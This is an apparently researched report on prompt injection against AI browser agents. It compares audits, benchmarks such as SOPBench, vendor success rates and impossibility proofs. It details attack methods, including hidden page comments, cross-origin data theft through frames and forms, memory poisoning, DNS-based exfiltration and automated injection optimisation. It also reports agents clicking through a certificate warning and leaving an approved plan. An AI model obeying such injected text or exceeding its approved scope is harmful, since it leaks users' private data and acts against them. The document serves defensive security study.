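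Finally, the user may sign in to an account during the task, which gives the agent access to it. Shapira and colleagues tested this with Operator, OpenAI's earlier remote agent, after the user had logged in to a test website. The user asked for a summary, mentioned going for coffee and told the agent to handle the job "end-to-end". Hidden instructions then led the agent to post an embarrassing comment from the user's account. Without the "end-to-end" wording, the researchers found it much harder to make Operator post without asking for confirmation.

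### Whether prompt injection can be solved

The case for isolation is strongest if nobody can reduce O to zero. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". At the time, the company was training an attacker model to find injections against the agent in Atlas, then training the agent to resist them. The attacker model had access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders do not. OpenAI still advised users to choose logged-out mode whenever a task did not need their accounts.

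David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its defences. He wants designers to rely on limits enforced by ordinary software, and he quotes a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a public forum would then have roughly the privileges of an anonymous commenter, which is close to what an isolated browser gives it.

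Willison is not impressed by products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds. *Building Browser Agents*, by a developer who ran such an agent for a year, likewise rejects even a 1% failure rate for a logged-in agent with access to banking, email and company systems.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, have tried to prove that a complete defence is impossible. They point out that an injection can be a false claim instead of a command. For example, an email might say that the department head has approved a refund, which would justify issuing it if the claim were true. If the agent can't check the claim, and the true and forged versions look identical to it, it must issue the refund with the same probability, q, in both cases. The agent then carries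 out the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate refund with probability 1 − q, so making one error rarer makes the other more common.

Only better evidence helps, such as a verified sender or an answer from the user. The proof does not show that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as agents work more independently, but this is not part of the theorem. The forum comment fits their description well, since a discussion could continue by email.

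*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a narrower impossibility result for filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. If such a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave some prompts exactly on the boundary of safety unchanged, and it can do little about unsafe prompts just beyond them. The result does not cover filters that block prompts, checks on the model's actions or human review, all of which products can use.

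*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports containment with a computer-checked proof about agents that lose certain tools as soon as they read untrusted content. If the system permanently revokes every tool that an injection could misuse, the agent is secure in a defined sense against a class of simple injections, however the model responds to the injected text. But the guarantee excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, including browsers, because the page a browser returns depends on the address. An agent that could no longer click after reading its first page would also be of little use for browsing.

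Supporters of logged-in browsing can accept all of this and still argue that an unsolved problem may become small enough to live with. People still use email although nobody has eliminated phishing. Attack success rates have also fallen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of 129 browser test scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Auto Mode turned on, compared with 3.7% without it. Auto Mode scans incoming content before the model processes it and blocks dangerous actions, so protection doesn't depend only on the model resisting injected instructions. In August 2026 Anthropic made Auto Mode the default on most plans for Claude Code, after outside testers failed in all 720 injection attempts.

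These results are evidence against the claim that browser agents must remain easy to fool, but they don't show that attacks never succeed. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in 20. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, since they drop the ones that fail and repeat the ones that work. Less than two weeks after the change of default, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

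The reply can still hold if the rate is above zero, though. With the invented numbers, a profile with ten logins and a 1% obedience rate has an average loss of about five cents per task, which many people would pay to avoid signing in repeatedly. That average includes a small chance of a very large loss, and it would rise if hostile text became more common. In November 2025 OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique widely, but they have more to gain from it as more people let agents work in signed-in browsers.

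The dispute hardly matters for a task that needs no account, such as the forum summary, because logged-in accounts only add risk. To answer email, the agent needs access to the mailbox in either browser, so the user has to accept some chance that it will follow instructions in a malicious message. An isolated browser can still keep the bank and the other eight services out of that session.

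## Audits of what agents in real browsers can reach

Agents in logged-in browsers vary in what they can reach, because each maker decides how much of a page the agent receives and what it can do there. The loss calculation was based on the assumption that an agent can reach every account in the profile. Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington compared seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. Four of them gave the agent enough access that a successful prompt injection could carry data from one origin to another.

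The seven were Brave, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot, Firefox, Perplexity Comet and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, which the researchers call Claude for Chrome. They tested Atlas twice, once with its ordinary chat sidebar and once in agent mode, in which ChatGPT could click and type. They gave agent mode the user's logins and set Claude to carry out its plans without asking for approval, so the results for Atlas's agent mode and Claude come from permissive settings.

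### Test pages about Alice

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built web pages about an invented person named Alice. Each part of a page mentions a different animal that Alice likes, so an agent's list of animals shows which parts it has read. On one page, the main text mentions cats, and a frame (a second page embedded in the first, as many ads are) mentions horses. Another page mentions pigs if the browser has a certain cookie and cows if it doesn't. That page also mentions donkeys in a hidden element and fish far below the visible area.

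The researchers hosted the pages on two domains, so they could place a frame or tab from one origin beside a page from another. They recorded a "yes" if an agent succeeded even once, and after a failure they repeated the attempt at least three times in new chats. A "yes" is therefore more reliable than a "no", since an agent that does something on one attempt in ten will fail three attempts in a row about 73% of the time.

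| Agent | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Read text the user had typed | Read masked passwords | Typed on request | Ran its own JavaScript | Used earlier chats from other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas, sidebar | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | After switching to agent mode | No | Yes |
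| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Except passwords | No | Yes |

Web pages often use frames to combine content from parties that don't trust each other. For example, a webmail page may show another company's ad in a frame, and the same-origin policy stops the ad's scripts from reading the mail. Four agents read both the page and the frame, regardless of origin. The others ignored all frames, even those from the page's own origin, which the policy lets the page's scripts read.

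Copilot ignored frames but read every open tab without asking. Brave, Gemini and Claude read a second tab only when the user included it. The Atlas sidebar suggested introducing the tabs one by one in the chat, but when the researchers did so, it sometimes answered from pages they had visited earlier.

Every agent mentioned pigs, so all of them saw pages as the signed-in user did. Even Firefox's assistant, the most limited of the group, would receive private text if the user asked it to summarize a page behind a login. But it could not click or type, so an attacker would have had far fewer ways to extract that text.

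Claude and Atlas's agent mode could read a password shown on screen only as dots. The dots hide a password from someone looking over the user's shoulder, but the text is still in the page's code. These two agents and the Atlas sidebar also read the hidden donkeys, so they could have read an attacker's hidden comment.

The researchers then tried a page with instructions for agents to type a word into each of two boxes, and told each agent to take any action the page specified. In agent mode, Atlas typed the words. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. The researchers were testing basic responsiveness and did not try to write an injection sophisticated enough to get past the refusals.

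Claude was the only agent that ran its own JavaScript. Anthropic built it as an extension with permission to access content on all sites, while the other makers built their agents into the browser. At the researchers' request, Claude changed the background colour of a page and of a frame from another origin. A script with that access can alter whatever the user sees or submits on the page.

### Theft, forged actions and poisoned memory

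Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe three ways to exploit this access. In the first, cross-origin data theft, a malicious page contains a frame with private content, a form that submits itself and an injection. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the frame along with the page and follows the injection by typing the summary into the form, which sends the private content to the attacker.

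The researchers carried out this theft on Atlas in agent mode, and also the reverse, in which a malicious frame steals from the page around it. The second version is more worrying for ordinary browsing because many trustworthy pages carry frames from advertisers, while sites with private content often refuse to load inside another site's page or load there without the user's login.

In the second attack, cross-origin action forgery, the agent changes something on another site instead of reading from it. For example, it might submit a form there using the user's login. The researchers demonstrated part of this on Claude. They put instructions in a frame to alter the page around it, and Claude used JavaScript to add "Summary Done!" to that page. But Claude asked for approval first, and the researchers gave it. They showed that the extension can change a page from a different origin, but not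 that a page can make it do so against the user's wishes.

The third attack, memory poisoning, needs no instruction. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven that it had gathered from different pages and past conversations. A malicious page could have added a false entry, such as "monkeys", to that list. In a more serious case, a user might visit a fake bank site that gives a false phone number. The agent might recognize the site as fake, but weeks later it could retrieve the number from memory without the signs that the site was fake.

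The University of Washington suggests that instructions an agent would reject on a web page could get through in the same way if the agent later finds them in its own memory. Roesner and three co-authors tested this more directly in July 2026. They found that text planted in an agent's memory files could be used to attack current and future sessions, though its effectiveness varied by system and model, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*.

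Of the seven products, the audit demonstrated a working data theft only on Atlas. The agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions, since they could read across origins and type into pages, but the researchers had no working injection for them. They measured R from the loss calculation, whether an asset is within reach, but not O, how often the agent obeys hostile text. Two agents with identical rows in the table could differ a hundredfold in how often attacks succeed, and measuring that rate takes repeated experiments.

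### How the vendors responded

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publication. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied by publication. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded.

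OpenAI's objection has some basis, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe the injection in their Atlas demonstration as simplified. The objection is relevant to how easily attackers could rob Atlas users, but it doesn't answer the researchers' main claim that the browser does nothing further to keep the two origins apart once an injection succeeds. A more elaborate injection would not have changed that finding, and OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that injections would probably never disappear.

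In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner "go so far as to recommend that users avoid" agentic browsers for now. On the accompanying website, they give the milder advice to "proceed with caution". They single out Claude in Chrome there because it can run JavaScript, and rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Microsoft, which makes Edge, supported the research with gifts. The researchers published their prompts and test pages, so others can check the ratings.

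### Limits in the software and refusals by the model

An agent may not perform an action either because its software provides no way to do it or because the model refuses. A missing capability is an architectural limit that holds whatever an attacker writes, whereas the right wording can get past a refusal.

Firefox's architecture clearly kept the chatbot from reading text inside frames. When the user clicked "Summarize page", Firefox put the page's title and main text into a prompt that the user could see, and sent it to the chatbot. The prompt left out text inside frames, so no instruction on the page could make the chatbot read it. The reason for the Atlas sidebar's restriction was less clear. The sidebar sometimes included text from frames during the researchers' early trials but never in the final tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the restriction came from the model's behavior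 rather than a lack of access to the text.

Testers can't distinguish the two kinds of limit from outside, because in both cases they see only that nothing happened. Asking the agent isn't a reliable way to find out, since a model's description of its own tools can be wrong. Copilot's response to the researchers was that it could not control elements on a site, which was probably accurate. Testers can confirm that an agent has an ability by seeing it succeed once, but they can't establish that it lacks one from any number of refusals.

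Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests from April 2025 in which several malicious pages made the agent send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. One page used a fake system warning that contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and refused. An auditor who had tried only the corrected version might have recorded the mailbox as safe from this attack. Perplexity says it closed the gaps before releasing the browser.

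Auditors can learn more if they look inside the product. In *Claude in Chrome*, security researchers at Zenity Labs extracted the instructions Anthropic gives the model, including its list of tools. They confirmed that Claude could run JavaScript and found that it could also list the network requests a tab makes. The list omits the requests' contents, but their addresses can include login tokens and session identifiers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not test for this with their pages, so someone relying on their results would have underestimated what the extension could reach.

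Zenity Labs also tested Claude's more cautious mode, in which the user approves a plan listing the intended steps and sites. The testers approved a plan to summarize a page, and Claude then opened Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. Nothing malicious had happened, but the plan evidently did not technically block Claude from opening other sites. Zenity Labs calls the protective rules in Claude's instructions "soft boundaries" because they are not technical barriers either.

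A browser's security warning doesn't reliably stop an agent if the model can dismiss it. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents on a site whose security certificate no recognized authority had issued. Browser Use, the agent that opens a clean browser on the user's computer, displayed the usual warning, but the Claude model controlling it clicked through to finish its task.

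Ukani and colleagues also found that isolating an agent's browser can remove protections along with the logins. They sent each agent to a harmless test page on Google's list of phishing sites. Six of the eight agents gave no warning, including OpenAI's remote ChatGPT agent and Google's remote Project Mariner. Only Anthropic's two agents showed one, because they worked in ordinary copies of Firefox and Chrome, which have built-in warnings. If an agent in a separate browser reaches a fake bank page and asks the user to sign in, the user may assume that the browser has already checked the site.

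The researchers counted 30 privacy concerns across the eight products, but not all of them are ways to steal from the user. Seven are only that the model runs on a company's servers. The team read Browser Use's source code to learn details such as which profile it opens, which outsiders can't do for most commercial products.

### Trust zones and old web vulnerabilities

If refusals can fail, it is safer to find where data crosses a boundary and put limits there. Trail of Bits tried to do this for agentic browsers in general in January 2026, based on assessments of several products. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so users can't tell whether their browser was assessed or has since improved.

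The firm divides an agentic browser into four trust zones. The chat context is the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the model. Browsing origins are the sites where the user has private data, each a zone of its own, and the external network is everything else, including attackers' pages. The four data flows from the firm's analysis cross between these zones, and Trail of Bits gives each a name:

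| Name | What crosses | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text enters the chat | A planted document changes the agent's answer |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the chat | The agent reads the user's name on a signed-in page |
| REV_CTX_IN | The chat changes the user's state on a site or in the browser | The agent opens a link that logs the user in to the attacker's account |
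| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent opens a web address that contains the user's name |

The full theft of private data combines INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. The login example is less obvious because the attacker gives the user access to the attacker's account instead of taking access to the user's. The user doesn't notice the switch and may later enter private information there, where the attacker can see it.

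Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two long-standing web vulnerabilities. In cross-site scripting, a site fails to separate a visitor's text from its own code, so an attacker's text runs as a script inside the trusted page. Prompt injection similarly exploits a failure to separate data from instructions. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a forged request. An agent that opens a signed-in site on an attacker's instructions has the same effect.

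In persistent cross-site scripting, the attacker's text stays on a site and affects everyone who views it. The testers reproduced this with an Instagram direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarize the last message received, the agent followed instructions in that message and leaked contact names or snippets of other messages. The user had not visited a suspicious site, and the attacker only needed to be able to send a message.

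Restricting agents to approved sites did not reliably prevent data leaks. In one test, the agent could open only certain domains, so the testers had it request a nonexistent subdomain of an approved domain, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. The computer still had to look up the name, and anyone able to watch unencrypted DNS lookups could read the data.

Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that can't use the user's cookies, history or stored data. The firm concedes that this removes much of the convenience that draws people to these products. Users could sign in again in the separate browser when a task requires it. Another option is to replace the general browsing tool with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail, although a developer might need dozens of them. The firm also suggests showing users the exact text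 sent to the model, including invisible parts, but expects people to approve long documents without reading them.

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. With an empty list, the agent could open any address. With one origin on the list, it could send requests only to that origin, and with two or more it could send none, because nobody could tell which source had influenced the model.

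This policy stops the attack in the forum example. The forum's origin goes on the list as soon as the agent reads the thread, so the browser blocks the webmail regardless of the instructions in the hidden comment. But the policy also blocks much of what people want from an agent. After reading one airline's prices, the agent could not look up another's in the same chat. The policy also would not stop every theft. In the Instagram attack, the malicious message and the private ones share an origin, and the agent could send the stolen text back through Instagram's own chat.

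Google acknowledges the same problem in Chrome, writing that a compromised agent with access to arbitrary sites can create "what is effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Site Isolation is Chrome's system for keeping sites apart. Google's fix is less strict than Trail of Bits' proposal because it lets Gemini use several origins if they relate to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not find out how Chrome determines which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence the result.

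### Changes since the tests

OpenAI was still changing Atlas while Roesner and Kohlbrenner finished their audit. In February 2026, it made agent mode more persistent with tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. OpenAI has since retired the browser, so nobody can repeat the audit's one complete attack on the original product.

Anthropic now reports that attacks on Claude in Chrome succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. The figure measures how often the agent obeys an attacker, so it could be accurate even if the extension can still reach everything it could at the time of the audit.

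All three products that Roesner and Kohlbrenner rated as more secure have gained new abilities. Copilot, which responded in the tests that it could not control a page, can now click and type in Edge. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* explains that it uses the browser's cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is, but it can't access saved passwords, autofill data or the wallet. Microsoft advises people who don't want to share their logins to delete their cookies or create a new profile first. Mozilla is testing a Firefox assistant that works with the user's tabs and browsing history, according to its *Get started with Smart Window*.

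Brave's agent can now act on pages too, but Brave chose the separation that Trail of Bits recommends. When a user turns the feature on, Brave creates a new profile for the agent that shares no cookies or logins with the user's regular profile. The feature is off by default, and Brave had opened it to early testers in all release channels by May 2026.

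## Controlled attack experiments and their success rates

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit showed what an attacker could reach through an agent that followed the attacker's instructions. In controlled experiments, researchers put hostile text on a page, make sure the agent reads it, and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

In the loss calculation, these tests set M, the chance of meeting hostile text, and R, the chance that the asset is within reach, to 1. The attack success rate then combines O, the chance that the agent obeys, with T, the chance that the harmful step gets through. Because most pages contain no attack, a 50% success rate doesn't mean that half of all browsing sessions end in a theft.

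### A private page, then a hostile one

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a set of web pages and tasks for testing how often an agent carries private data from one origin to another. In each attack, the user first gives the agent an ordinary task on a page with private data, such as a bank account or an airline booking. The user then sends the agent to a page on a different site with another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has written an instruction in that comment telling the agent to post the data from the first page.

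The agent can comply without returning to the bank's website because the bank details are still in its history of what it has read and done.

The researchers used ten kinds of private page: shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, personnel portals, document workspaces, insurers and pharmacies. The destinations were X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages were imitations that GPT-5.4 generated with invented personal data, so a successful attack couldn't expose anyone. The researchers also saved copies of a few real pages.

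The scoring was strict, counting a run as a leak only if the agent's text exactly matched the data the attacker wanted. Posting a card number with one digit missing would not have counted. But the test also helped the attacker, because each injection asked for data the agent had just handled. Someone posting a comment on Reddit would rarely know whether a reader's agent had come from a pharmacy or a bank.

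Wang and colleagues tested five browsers. The open-source ones were VisualWebArena and SeeAct, both older research systems, and the newer BrowserOS. The researchers could automate these three, so they ran each of the 50 combinations of private page and destination 100 times for every pairing of browser and model. They had to operate Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas by hand, so they ran each combination only three times.

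Three runs are too few to reliably estimate the leak rate for a single combination, because an agent that leaks half the time has a one-in-four chance of leaking in all three runs or in none. The totals across all 50 combinations are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference that could be due to chance.

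The destination mattered a good deal. These are the average leak rates for three of the destinations, across all ten kinds of private page, when the researchers wrote the injections by hand:

| Browser and model | X | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS, GPT-5.4 | 54% | 20% | 98% |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 60% | 93% |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67% | 97% |

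An attacker can control an entire Google Form, but only a post or comment on Reddit. People also use forms to submit personal details, so a request for those details may look less suspicious in a form than on Reddit.

The software around the model also affected success rates. With the same GPT-5.4 model and hand-written attacks, SeeAct leaked data to X in 95% of runs on average, compared with 54% for BrowserOS. BrowserOS's instructions to its model include a warning about prompt injection, which Wang and colleagues suggest is one possible reason newer browsers did better.

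The imitation pages don't seem to have made the attacks much easier. On the saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data to X in 40% to 61% of runs, depending on the kind of private page, and to Google Forms in 97% or 98%.

### Attacks that improve through rehearsal

The hand-written injections combined several known tricks and matched the content around them. On X they looked like a note among the replies, and on GitHub like guidance for handling a software issue. Wang and colleagues also automated the writing of injections for the open-source browsers.

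They adapted TAP, a technique other researchers had developed to get past models' refusals. One copy of GPT-5.4 proposes several wordings. The agent then performs the complete two-stage task with each, and a second copy scores the result and explains why the wording worked or failed. The first copy uses the best wordings and these explanations to write the next batch.

This raised the leak rate of SeeAct with OpenAI's o3 model from 42% to 84% in one combination, an airline page followed by Reddit. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, the average rate rose from 20% to about 54% on Reddit and from 54% to 69% on X. Much of BrowserOS's apparent resistance on Reddit had depended on the wording the researchers tried first.

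The optimised attack reached these higher rates after rehearsals on the same kind of system. An attacker with time and enough test accounts can rehearse on any product that is free to install. The researchers did not try the optimised attack on Comet or Atlas because each rehearsal would have needed a person at the keyboard. The rates for those two products are therefore for a fixed, hand-written attack, and a patient attacker might do better.

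### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested for leaks without an attacker. They embedded a private page in the destination page as a frame, then asked BrowserOS to summarize the whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. BrowserOS wrote the private data in the box in every run, with all three models tested.

When the agent visited the private page and the destination one after the other, with no injected text, it never leaked its history. In the frame test, the user had asked for a summary of everything on the page, and the agent included the frame because it did not distinguish between the two origins.

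A clean profile would often keep private data out of the frame. On the live web, a framed page can show private data only if the browser sends a login with its request for the page. Without a login, the agent would usually find a sign-in page or an empty frame.

An isolated browser would not have helped in the two-stage attack, where the data reached the attacker through the agent's history. Suppose a user signs in to a pharmacy in an isolated browser, has the agent check an order, and then asks it to fill in a survey in the same conversation. The survey's author can ask for the details of the order. The isolated browser keeps the agent away from the user's mailbox and bank, but the order is in the agent's history because the pharmacy task required it.

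Starting a new conversation for the survey would keep the order out of the agent's history, unless the product carries memories between chats, as several of the browsers in the University of Washington audit did. Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, which tracks where data came from and prompts the user before the agent writes it to another origin.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

By December 2025, OpenAI was using an attacker model to search for prompt injections that worked on the agent in Atlas. It trained this model by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that got the agent to complete a harmful task so that the model would learn to favor similar approaches.

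The attacker model could also test a draft injection by sending it to a simulator, which predicted how the Atlas agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model then revised the draft and ran the simulation again, several times if necessary.

OpenAI trained its automated attacker with reinforcement learning because a harmful task can take many steps, with no sign of success until the end. According to the company, most earlier automated attackers had found simpler failures, such as making an agent output a particular phrase or take one unintended action. The new attacker could lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

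One of its discoveries was the email that made the agent send a resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply, even though the user's instruction was narrow and sensible. The attacker needed only the user's email address and an agent that would read the inbox.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this one and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to find weaknesses in its monitoring and in the model's safety instructions. The company published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so while its account is good evidence that the attacks existed, it is weak evidence of how much safer Atlas became.

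### Anthropic's published rates

In 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tried and combined many injection techniques known to work. The attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic compared models without added safeguards, with the safeguards from the extension's first release, and with improved safeguards. The 1% success rate that PYMNTS reported for the extension comes from this period.

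A later test was harder, or at least produced much higher rates. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives these figures for browser use:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

The 0.68% rate is one success in 148. Most of the two older models' protection came from safeguards, while Mythos Preview resisted almost all attacks without them.

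Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a newer browser test with 110 environments that Anthropic kept out of the model's training. The attacker made ten attempts in each environment. Professional testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on its newer models. A program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked.

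Anthropic ran the test in Cowork, once with its protections against prompt injection turned off and once with Auto Mode on:

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Environments with a success, safeguards off | Successful attempts, Auto Mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
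| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Cowork always scans page content for injections, even when Auto Mode is off, so none of its users run the unprotected version. Auto Mode adds a check on the agent's actions. Anthropic doesn't give an attack success rate for the browser with the scans alone, so the rate with Auto Mode off is unknown, though it probably lies between the rate with no protections and the rate with both.

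The unprotected rate for Fable 5.1 was partly the result of another safety measure, a filter that passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. The filter did this in 16% of attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. By Anthropic's percentages, about one attempt in six succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 did. The filter may have picked out unusually effective attacks, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Still, a user who chooses the newest model may sometimes be relying on an older model's resistance to injection.

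Anthropic manually checked the successful attacks and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. However, an attacker who can get an agent to do something minor may only need a different scenario to make it do something serious.

The zero success rates with Auto Mode are the best browser results among these tests. But the attacks were tuned to an older model, and the testers did not refine them against Fable 5.1 or Auto Mode. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

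Anthropic has released newer models since then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test but refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and its system card also covers prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

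### Gray Swan's comparison of several companies' models

The security firm Gray Swan runs a test that covers models from more than one company. It holds public competitions in which people try to make AI agents leak data, destroy files or spend money, then reuses the attacks that work on many models. The version in Anthropic's September document has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, covering coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen. The test is relevant to browser agents, though it isn't specific to browsers.

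An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, the chances were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Rates were much higher a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

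Anthropic's lead in the recent version is large, but the test conditions differed between companies. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's specific protections against injection, but with its general filters and the switch to older models. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own protections. Gray Swan's competitors had also attacked some models directly. Those models tend to do worse because the attacks fit them, so Anthropic left them out to make the comparison fairer.

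### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Atlas's 66% and Anthropic's 0% come from different attacks, tasks, models and rules for counting. Any of these can change a rate by more than the difference between two products, so the two rates don't show that one product was far safer.

The clearest case is from Anthropic's coding tests, in which an automated attacker called Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against the original version, with no injection safeguards, Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, and the order reversed:

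| Attacker | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Shade | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Stronger Shade | 90.93% | 56.87% |

Both tests used the same scenarios, and both attackers had trained on them. Real attackers lack that advantage, and Anthropic regards the second result as a stress test. But someone choosing a model from the first row alone would have picked the wrong one for resisting the second attacker.

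Adding more attacks can also change the success rate. The Decoder's report on the launch of Opus 5 listed a 2.0% attack success rate for the model on Gray Swan's benchmark after 15 attempts. The September document lists 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report in between.

The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per environment. In the same runs of Fable 5.1 in the browser test, 2.64% of attempts worked, and 9% of environments had at least one attempt that worked. The per-attempt rate is the better measure of a user's risk from reading one comment, while the per-environment rate matters more when an attacker can post many versions of a comment.

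Success rates also depend on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the same model controlled a computer through its screen, an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Products built on one model can differ just as widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 61% of SOPBench runs in Comet, while attacks in Anthropic's own browser test had a 4.05% success rate against it with safeguards. The whole gap can't be attributed to Comet, because agents in SOPBench were asked to copy data they had just seen, and Anthropic's attacks had other goals. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about one time in six when it was the fallback model, but Anthropic reports a rate of less than 0.08% for Claude in Chrome running the same model.

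Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier reports had in fact let the model reason before it answered. With the labels corrected, the attack success rate against Opus 5 in the September computer-use test was 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without it.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons across tests, because the attacks and scoring stay fixed. SOPBench provides good evidence that optimised attack wording works better than hand-written wording, and Anthropic's tables provide good evidence that its safeguards help, but neither is a sound basis for ranking products.

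### The missing comparison

None of these tests ran the same attacks on the same agent with and without saved logins, which is the comparison someone choosing between the two kinds of browser most needs. SOPBench varied the private page, the destination, the browser, the model and the wording, but the private data was always in the agent's history before the attack began. Anthropic varied the model and the safeguards. OpenAI described its automated attacker and recommended Atlas's logged-out mode in the same article, but did not report how many of the attacker's injections failed in that mode.

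An empty browser would stop any attack that depends on an existing login. The outcome is harder to predict once the agent reaches the sign-in page. The interruption might give the model a second chance to notice that the user never asked for anything involving that account, or the user might sign in when the agent asks.

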